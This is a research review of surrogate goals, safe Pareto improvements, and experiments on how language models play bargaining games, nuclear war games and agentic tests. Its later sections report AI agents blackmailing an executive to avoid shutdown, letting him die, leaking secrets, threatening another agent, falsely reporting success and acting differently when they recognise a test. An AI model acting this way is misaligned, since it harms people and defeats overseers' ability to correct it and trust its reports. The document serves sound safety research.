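*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether language models can treat ordinary and harmless threats alike. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with a threat of both kinds that would cost the threatener the same amount to carry out. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn its own money.

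The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one. This worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, it responds to the rewritten version.

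The last step keeps the model from refusing because it has reasoned that the threat is harmless. Further training on examples worked about as well as the three steps but had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, further training changed the models' choices by about 9%, compared with roughly 1–5% for the three-step method.

The models were from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. The experiment also tested only the target, since no coercer chose which threat to make. It is therefore evidence that an agent can have a surrogate goal, but not that a coercer would threaten that goal instead of the agent's original ones.

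### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such a change safe if it is certain to leave everyone at least as well off, however the players would have played the original game.

In their example, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. A country can send an army or just its leader. An army is always the better choice for a country acting alone, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim −5. Both representatives will therefore raise armies, and if both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

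The countries can avoid war by instead telling their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war.

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives use without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
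| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so the representatives have the same reasons as before to demand or hold back. If they would have gone to war, they now make clashing demands and nobody dies. Otherwise the countries' payoffs don't change. Neither country needs to predict what the representatives will do. If each would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in one equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

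Each country must make its instructions depend on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise one could disarm and the other invade. The argument also needs two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption would fail if a representative decided to demand the desert because the war wasn't real.

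#### Selling the harm

Recent work extends the method to more games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to infer that one game will turn out better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) uses commitments that others can verify afterwards.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players settle a conflict on paper. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers first agree on what each pair of written answers will lead to. Each driver then writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their answers.

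If both write "dare", they swerve in reality, get 3 each, and each pay 12 to an outsider. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, so daring is as risky as before. But nobody crashes, and the outsider will pay something in advance for the chance of receiving 24. In the equilibrium where each driver dares with probability 1/6, both dare with probability 1/36, so that chance is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the outsider pays this much, the drivers' combined average payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could get together.

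Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods that don't need an outsider, using 50,000 random games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Paper games in which the players could pay each other offered safe improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because players can divide the gains in many ways.

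#### Would agents agree to one?

An agent may turn down a safe improvement that would benefit everyone, because the improvement could change how others bargain. If clashing demands no longer lead to war, each side has less reason to keep its demands modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

One remedy is for each agent to show that it demands no more than it would have demanded if the other had rejected the improvement. In the agenda's example, A and B are negotiating over the values of an AI that will succeed them. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both keep these demands, but each adds a clause to its program that commits it to fight without doomsday devices if the other has the same clause and their demands clash.

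DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which each agent would prefer to use a program of this general kind. With their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. The result assumes that each agent can verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose, and that it does not expect agents who reject such clauses to bargain harder against those who accept them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether the result holds under weaker assumptions.

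Timing may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain still has something to lose from threats against that goal. But an agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later draw the threats, can bargain recklessly, which would give other agents less reason to cooperate with it.

Oesterheld himself pointed out a gap in the argument for these proposals. A safe improvement is better than the default, but the players may have other options. If Aliceland can bind its representative to new instructions, it could order the representative to send an army and demand the desert whatever Bobbesia does. Bobbesia could do the same, and the two countries would be back in a commitment race.

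## Whether language models respond to payoffs or to framing

Refusing to give in to threats deters an agent only if the agent stops making threats that gain it nothing. Anyone who plans to refuse threats from AI systems therefore needs to know what those systems respond to. If a system responds to payoffs, changing them should change what it does, and rewording the same situation should not. If it acts on dispositions from its training, new wording may bring out a different disposition and affect its behavior as much as a change in payoffs would.

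Language models are convenient for testing this because a researcher can give the same model the same game many times and change one thing at a time. Most of the experiments measure cooperation or escalation and, unlike the blackmail tests in the next section, provide little evidence about threats themselves.

### Changing the payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other one-shot games in which self-interest leads to a bad result for everyone. In one, each of two sellers has a reason to undercut the other until both charge the lowest price. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. The five modern models defected nearly every time, as expected from the payoffs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

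The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation the better choice. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to transfer 2 to the other player. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

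A mediator can achieve something similar. Players may let the mediator choose for them, and it cooperates if both do so and defects if only one does. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In the remaining arrangements, they played repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose records they could see.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved |
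|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with records that include the partners' own past partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that scored best became more common. The average payoff rose to at least 99% of the possible gain when the models had repeated play, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% when they had none of these.

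So payoffs made a large difference, but they don't explain why contracts worked so much better than reputation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but that everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. As with the folk theorem, the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

When partners changed, models cooperated more if the game was likely to end sooner, even though a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect its reputation. With a fixed partner, the chance of another round did not affect cooperation. This is less surprising, because the researchers tested chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, and 50% is already enough to make cooperation worthwhile in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

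A more precise test changes the numbers within one game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. Suppose a model takes "70% similar" to mean a 70% chance that the other agent will make the same choice, and expects it to defect otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 1.4, which is 70% of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2, while defecting is worth 1. The two choices are worth the same at 50% similarity.

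Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. Evidential decision theory treats the correlation between their choices as a reason to cooperate, while causal decision theory recommends defecting however similar the agents are.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the similarity score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and completed the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues then changed the payoffs for five of the models:

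| Change to the payoffs | Break-even similarity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 3 or by 10 | Still 50% | No important change |
| Add 3 to a player's payoff when the other cooperates | 20% | Three models switched to cooperation at much lower similarity |
| Add 7 to a player's payoff when the other cooperates | 10% | The same three switched at much lower similarity |

The three were Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4. They now almost always cooperated once similarity reached a point between 10% and 30%. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, it switched more sharply, close to the calculated threshold of 50%. This is some of the best evidence that language models can respond to payoffs, because the models changed their behaviour when the calculation favoured a change and not otherwise. But GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, as causal decision theory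 recommends.

### Changing the wording

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how models play games presented as stories. They built 1,535 scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and gave each scenario the structure of one of six small games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

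Each of 15 models played both sides of every scenario. They missed the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39% of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas they reached it 47% of the time, far more often than one would expect from CoopEval's results for modern models.

To find out how much the story mattered, Cobben and colleagues presented the same games in three ways. The first version described the consequences only in words, and the second added the payoffs as numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding the numbers reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average and raised the share of equilibrium play by 7.7 points. When the third version removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action, defection, in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

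The payoff view may well explain part of the change when the story is removed, because the story contains payoffs the table leaves out. Autonomous weapons might kill civilians, for example, and a model that gives weight to civilians faces a different game once the prompt no longer mentions them. But those payoffs don't explain why models cooperated less when the researchers added numbers, because the full story was still in the prompt. Cobben and colleagues think the numbers set off a more self-interested kind of reasoning.

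Models still responded to incentives within the stories, sometimes with bad results. Telling them about a trusted mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, while contracts raised it by 3. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages between the players, because models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Driving on is the best response if the other side does swerve, but in these crashes both models drove on.

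#### The same information in other words

Kundu and colleagues varied the wording as well as the payoffs. In one version, they replaced "70% similar" with "30% different", which conveys the same information. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before. Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, always defected.

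In another version, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, so it was no evidence about how the other agent would choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly ignored the score, though at 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

Two of the models that followed the payoff calculation closely responded differently to a similarity score with no evidence behind it. Gemini adjusted correctly when the benefits of cooperation changed, but not when the evidence for similarity disappeared. A model can calculate payoffs well and still accept an unsupported number from the prompt, so an opponent might be able to manipulate it with a false similarity score.

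Some prompts give the model most of its strategy. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round settled on the equilibrium. Agents given a different prompt, for a ten-round game, lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. But these agents had been told that everyone gains when bids fall, and advised to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment shows that models can carry out such a plan, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose one unprompted.

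#### The Greenland crisis

Wording also matters in settings closer to coercion. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, studied a crisis based on the American push to acquire Greenland from Denmark. They first described it as a small game:

| Greenland game | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| United States offers partnership | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| United States applies pressure | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

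The United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does. Denmark's best response to pressure is to accept, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so coercion should succeed if both countries follow their payoffs.

Eight models then played a larger version over five rounds, in the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each round, every player chose among eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution or conceding. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave the alliance.

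With the basic prompt, 87% of play in the English-language games was cooperative, and 10.7% of actions were escalatory. Escalation rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, but was 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. An index combining escalation, lying and norm-breaking rose for all eight models under the coercive wording, by 0.183 for Kimi K2.6 but only 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7.

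The high rate of cooperation is weaker evidence against the payoff view than it may seem. The table describes one decision by two players, while the simulation had six players and five rounds. The researchers also never varied the payoffs during play. The coercive wording may also have changed what the players expected. If Denmark thinks the United States might take Greenland, it has a better reason to arm, so some of the extra escalation could be a sensible response to new information.

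The data have problems too. Adl and Williams classified 317 of the 2,572 English games as output from a mock program rather than a real model, but kept them in the main sample. The simulation also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a model failed to respond, which happened in 9–14% of rounds, depending on the model.

Neither problem is likely to account for the whole result. If 14% of rounds were failed calls, removing them would lower cooperation only from 87% to about 85%. If the mock games were spread evenly across the prompts, they could have caused at most 12 points of the 18-point rise in escalation. The wording probably made models escalate more, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

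### Differences between models

The choice of model often mattered more than either the payoffs or the wording. These are some of the results from Cobben and colleagues, as the share of cases in which a model playing both sides reached the highest total payoff:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
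| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models that read the same stories ranged from almost always cooperating to almost never cooperating. Payoffs alone can't explain this. General ability can't either, since Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how well it did.

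The table also contains evidence for the payoff view. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma but swerved in Chicken, where mutual defection is disastrous for both players. On average, the 15 models reached the best outcome in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, 30 percentage points more than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The games differed in their stories as well as their payoffs, but the obvious explanation is that the models were avoiding the worst outcome.

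GPT-5.2 probably did poorly in the Stag Hunt out of caution, since hunting hare is the safe choice. Reassurance might therefore improve its result more than changing the payoffs would.

How cooperative a model is in one experiment doesn't always predict how cooperative it is in another. Claude models were among the most cooperative in the stories, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in the Greenland crisis. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, where it was instructed to maximize its own points. Kimi K2.6 was the most escalatory model in the Greenland crisis but always cooperated with a sufficiently similar partner in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues.

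This suggests that training gives a model several dispositions, and that the prompt affects which one it acts on. That fits the view that learning determines how a model behaves, but the evidence is less direct than for agents trained from scratch, where researchers changed one part of the training and kept the rest the same. Commercial language models differ in data, size and almost every stage of training, so nobody can tell from these results which difference made Claude Opus 4.5 cooperate and Grok 4.1 Fast defect.

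Models' written reasoning may help explain their choices, though it may not reflect what determined them. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify 12,255 pieces of reasoning by four models. Reasoning about maximizing one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the result was bad for the group, and reasoning about total welfare was 21 points more common when the result was good for the group.

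### Simulated nuclear crises

Most of these games don't let players threaten one thing and do another. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a simulation that does. Two models lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis, such as a dispute over territory or scarce resources. They can signal intentions publicly and then act differently, and they remember the other side's earlier actions, especially shocking ones. Payne reports that the models tried both deception and intimidation.

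GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 war games against each other, with 329 turns in all. The two countries in the games are loosely based on the Cold War rivals, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. One has better technology but a weaker military.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 war games, and models launched strategic nuclear strikes three times, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. The Daily Perspective's *AI Models Chose Nuclear Strikes in 95% of Simulated War Games* (2026) reports that no model ever chose any of the eight de-escalation options, which included surrender.

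A summary from King's College London describes the 95% differently, as the share of scenarios in which models escalated by threatening nuclear strikes. The difference matters because a successful threat makes a strike unnecessary. If the models used nuclear weapons in 20 games, their threats mostly failed to make the other side back down. No model chose any of the eight de-escalation options, which also suggests that the threats failed, though a model could still have moved to a less violent action without choosing one of them.

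The models kept escalating against opponents who didn't back down, although a player who responds to payoffs should see little reason to threaten an opponent who never gives in. The models might be disposed to escalate, or escalating might be a best response in a crisis where backing down means losing everything. It is hard to tell which from only 21 games, spread across three models and several kinds of crisis.

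An older study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found much less nuclear use. All five models tested showed some escalation and tended to start arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that models have become more warlike since then, because the simulations were different. Payne's games began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis.

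League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, and answered the question in their title with "We Don't Know". One possible source is the game itself. In some wargames, a language model both plays a country and decides the outcome of each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's decisions as referee can then escalate a crisis even if the players are cautious. Matlin thinks such games can expose failures in AI agents but can't establish that an agent is safe.

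Handing decisions to machines could also make threats more effective. Payne's paper on the simulations, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), mentions experiments in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because they left less to human control. A driver in Chicken gets the same advantage by throwing out the steering wheel.

### How much the games reveal

#### Familiar games

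Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that defects may be repeating the textbook answer rather than reasoning from the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspected something like this when models did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the other games they tested, though they thought the game's simplicity might also explain the result.

Hiding the names of the actions doesn't always stop a model from recognizing the game. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, models chose between options called A0 and A1, but Kimi K2.6 still identified the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma in its reasoning. A story may not disguise a familiar game either. When two people read 30 of the stories by Cobben and colleagues without seeing any payoffs, they agreed on which game 26 of them described.

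This weakens one of the main findings about wording. Models defect in 91% of bare payoff tables and cooperate more in stories, possibly because they recognize the tables as textbook exercises but treat the stories as real decisions. If so, the tables measure knowledge of game theory, and the stories are a better guide to how models would act.

However, recall does not explain the results with changed payoffs well. A model that had memorized "defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma" would not start cooperating at 20% similarity when the benefits of cooperation rose. A model might instead have memorized the formula for the break-even point, but it would still be responding to payoffs when it applied that formula to new numbers.

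Models can also appear strategic when they are following a superficial habit. In the games where two players only need to pick the same option, models succeeded 85% of the time when they saw the payoffs, but many were choosing whichever option came first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

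#### Recognizing a test

A model might behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. To check for this, Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of the models they tested. It found signs that a model had recognized the test and changed its behaviour in 0.34% of samples, and in no more than 2% for any one model. The models were therefore probably not scheming openly to pass the test. The check can't rule out that a model recognized the test without writing this down, or that it behaves well whenever a prompt resembles the safety examples from its training.

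#### Nothing to lose

Language models have nothing real to gain or lose in these games. The students who played against extortion programs kept the money they earned, but a language model doesn't keep its points, and the missiles it launches are simulated. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, behaviour hardly changed. The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if the points meant nothing to the model.

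This objection is weaker for language models than for people. A person may talk about risking a war more freely than they would risk one, because a real war could kill them. A model that advises a government reads a description of the crisis and produces text, much as it does in a simulation, and its own payoff may be no more real than in the simulation. Simulated games alone can't show whether the model would treat the two situations differently, which is the important question.

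#### Newer models

None of these experiments tested a model released in late 2026. The newest models in them include GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Results for individual models go out of date quickly. For example, GPT-4o often cooperated when told to maximize its own points, but newer models almost never did unless something made cooperation the higher-scoring choice.

More capable models may become more willing to cooperate with agents like themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Under that theory, two sufficiently similar agents should cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. This could prevent some conflicts between AI systems, but Kundu and colleagues point out that similar agents might also collude against their users or other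 people.

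## Threats and blackmail in tests of AI agents

In many of the games in the previous section, researchers gave a model a list of moves and told it what each outcome was worth. An AI agent at work gets neither, only a task, some tools and whatever information it comes across, so it has to notice for itself that it could threaten someone.

### The blackmail test

The best-known test of this kind is in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. A model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to shut it down that day and replace it with a system that has opposite goals. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. The agent can send emails without anyone's approval, and its instructions don't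 suggest blackmail.

In an early run, Claude Opus 4 told the executive that the affair would stay secret if he cancelled the shutdown, and that otherwise his wife and the board would learn of it. Like Row in Schelling's example, the model combined a threat with a promise.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. In a second version, it gave the models no goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. These are some of the blackmail rates:

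| Model | Replacement has opposite goals | Replacement has the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict over goals and the plan to replace the agent, no model blackmailed anyone.

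Some of these results fit the view that payoffs determine whether an agent resorts to blackmail. In the first version, the replacement will undo everything the agent has been instructed to work for. An agent about to be shut down has very little to lose from a failed threat, so almost any chance of success makes the threat worthwhile. In the second version, a better system will continue the same work, so the agent has much less reason to resist. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost entirely stopped blackmailing in this version.

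Claude Opus 4 mostly kept blackmailing. Some models that blackmailed in the second version wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities. We could treat survival as one more thing a model values, but nothing in the emails explains why Opus 4 would value it more than GPT-4.1 does. The difference probably comes from their training.

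The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic changed the agent's instructions as well as the replacement's goals. An instruction to pursue a "primary goal" may make a model more ruthless whatever is at stake.

Models are also hard to compare, because Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to get more misbehaviour from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. A low rate for another model may only mean that it needed a different prompt. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never blackmailed with the original prompt but did so 12% of the time after a small addition. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o is less affected, because Anthropic didn't adjust the prompts for either.

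#### A scenario with few ways out

Anthropic also removed the agent's other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who took over from Johnson would go ahead with the plan. Models generally preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when such ways were available.

The prompt also put the affair close to the news of the shutdown, which may have suggested that the agent was supposed to use it. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who explained that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". The 96% rate therefore measures how often Opus 4 made a threat when little else could have saved it, and is very weak evidence of how often agents would threaten people in ordinary work.

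But the agent didn't have to blackmail anyone. It could accept its replacement, and GPT-4o usually didn't use blackmail. Opus 4's blackmail rate also fell from 96% to 37% when Anthropic told it not to use people's personal affairs as leverage.

Some models harmed Johnson without demanding anything. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told his wife about the affair to create a crisis that would distract him from the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer blackmail him by threatening to reveal it.

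Anthropic tried a more extreme version in which Johnson was trapped in a room with too little oxygen and the agent could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in the results canceled the call more than half the time. This is brute force, since the agent stops the shutdown by leaving the person who would carry it out to die. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived.

A conflict over goals could also lead to harm when the agent's survival wasn't at stake. In a separate scenario, the emails guaranteed that the agent would keep its job, but the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal. All 16 models leaked secret documents to a supposed rival, at rates from 4% to 100%. Claude Opus 4 leaked them 84% of the time when its instructions put individual autonomy first and 2% of the time when they put ethical principles first.

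### Where the behaviour came from

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the source of the behaviour in Claude's training. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether the models had picked it up in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text, and later training had failed to remove it. They concluded that the second was the main cause.

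Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in the blackmail test treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave. It probably learned those expectations from science fiction.

There is some evidence for this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A larger collection of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, so the role of science fiction is still a hypothesis.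 But the fall is strong evidence that learning matters, because only the training changed.

Researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 more directly, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

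This suggests that the models learned something more general from the examples that gave reasons, and weren't just copying what an AI had done in similar text. If they had just been copying, thousands of examples of good behaviour should have been enough.

The models' written reasoning changed too. Before this training, a typical model that blackmailed called it an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because the stakes were high. After training on the advice examples, one model still listed blackmail as its first option and noted that its evidence could destroy Johnson's marriage, but then rejected the idea as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the model could still work out that a threat might succeed, but after training it gave more weight to the harm. A defender of the payoff view could call this a change in the model's payoffs, though the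 payoffs would then come from its training.

### When models recognize a test

A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. But the models may have known it was an evaluation. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized the test when it didn't write this down, and didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem.

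Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

The training experiments are somewhat better evidence. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. The models might still have recognized that the scenario was artificial.

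In the 2025 study, Anthropic examined the effect of test awareness by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted:

| What Opus 4 concluded | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was in a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| It was in a real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It did not decide | 13.8% | Not reported |

This could mean that tests underestimate how often models would blackmail people in real life. But a model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to decide the situation is real, so the belief may not have caused the behaviour.

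Asking the question itself also seems to have reduced blackmail. Even if Opus 4 had blackmailed Johnson every time it didn't decide whether it was in a test, its overall rate would have been about 30%, far below the 86% and 96% it reached without the question. Most of the time, the question led the model to conclude that it was in a test.

### AI managers and their subordinates

Agents in the blackmail test had a desperate reason to threaten someone, but *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested models with much less at stake. A model in a fictional office needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied spreadsheet, from another agent called Atlas, which politely refuses every time. The model can write to Atlas again, report that the work is done, or report that it has failed.

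The researchers ranked the model's messages on a nine-step scale, from a simple request to a threat to Atlas's existence. With no stated authority over Atlas, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened it in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60.

The models could have reported failure instead of making these threats, so a lack of alternatives can't explain them. Removing that option affected lying more than it affected threats. Grok and Gemini each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they couldn't report failure, but when they could, Gemini did so once and Grok never did.

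The models faced the same situation, so the difference between developers is good evidence that the behaviour is learned. However, Atlas was a Claude model, Haiku 4.5, and the other Claude models may have treated it more leniently for that reason. But Grok and Gemini escalated just as far when Atlas was a copy of themselves.

The payoff view can explain why a model might try a threat. The model could not carry one out, so a failed threat had no obvious downside, and any chance that Atlas would give in could make it worthwhile. But Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened Atlas in every conversation when Atlas had a real scheduling conflict, which a threat could not resolve. GPT-5.2 and Grok became somewhat milder in that case, as we would expect if they were responding to the chance of success.

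#### Rank and test awareness

Models threatened Atlas more often when the prompt made them its manager than when it made them its peer. When they couldn't see the nine-step scale, the four models not made by Anthropic threatened Atlas in 166 of 240 conversations as managers and 109 of 240 as peers. A manager's threat is more believable, so it may have a better chance of working. The models may also have learned from human writing that bosses talk this way. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

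DeepSeek's reasoning showed that it recognized a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer, but it threatened Atlas nearly every time in both roles. It tended to make its strongest threats when it recognized the test. Opus 4, by contrast, had blackmailed less when it thought it was in a test, so there may be no general rule for correcting test results for test awareness. A model that thinks it is being tested may try to show good behaviour, or may try to finish the task by any means the test seems to allow.

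A direct instruction worked better here than in the blackmail test. When Brazilek and colleagues told the models not to coerce Atlas, none of them threatened its existence.

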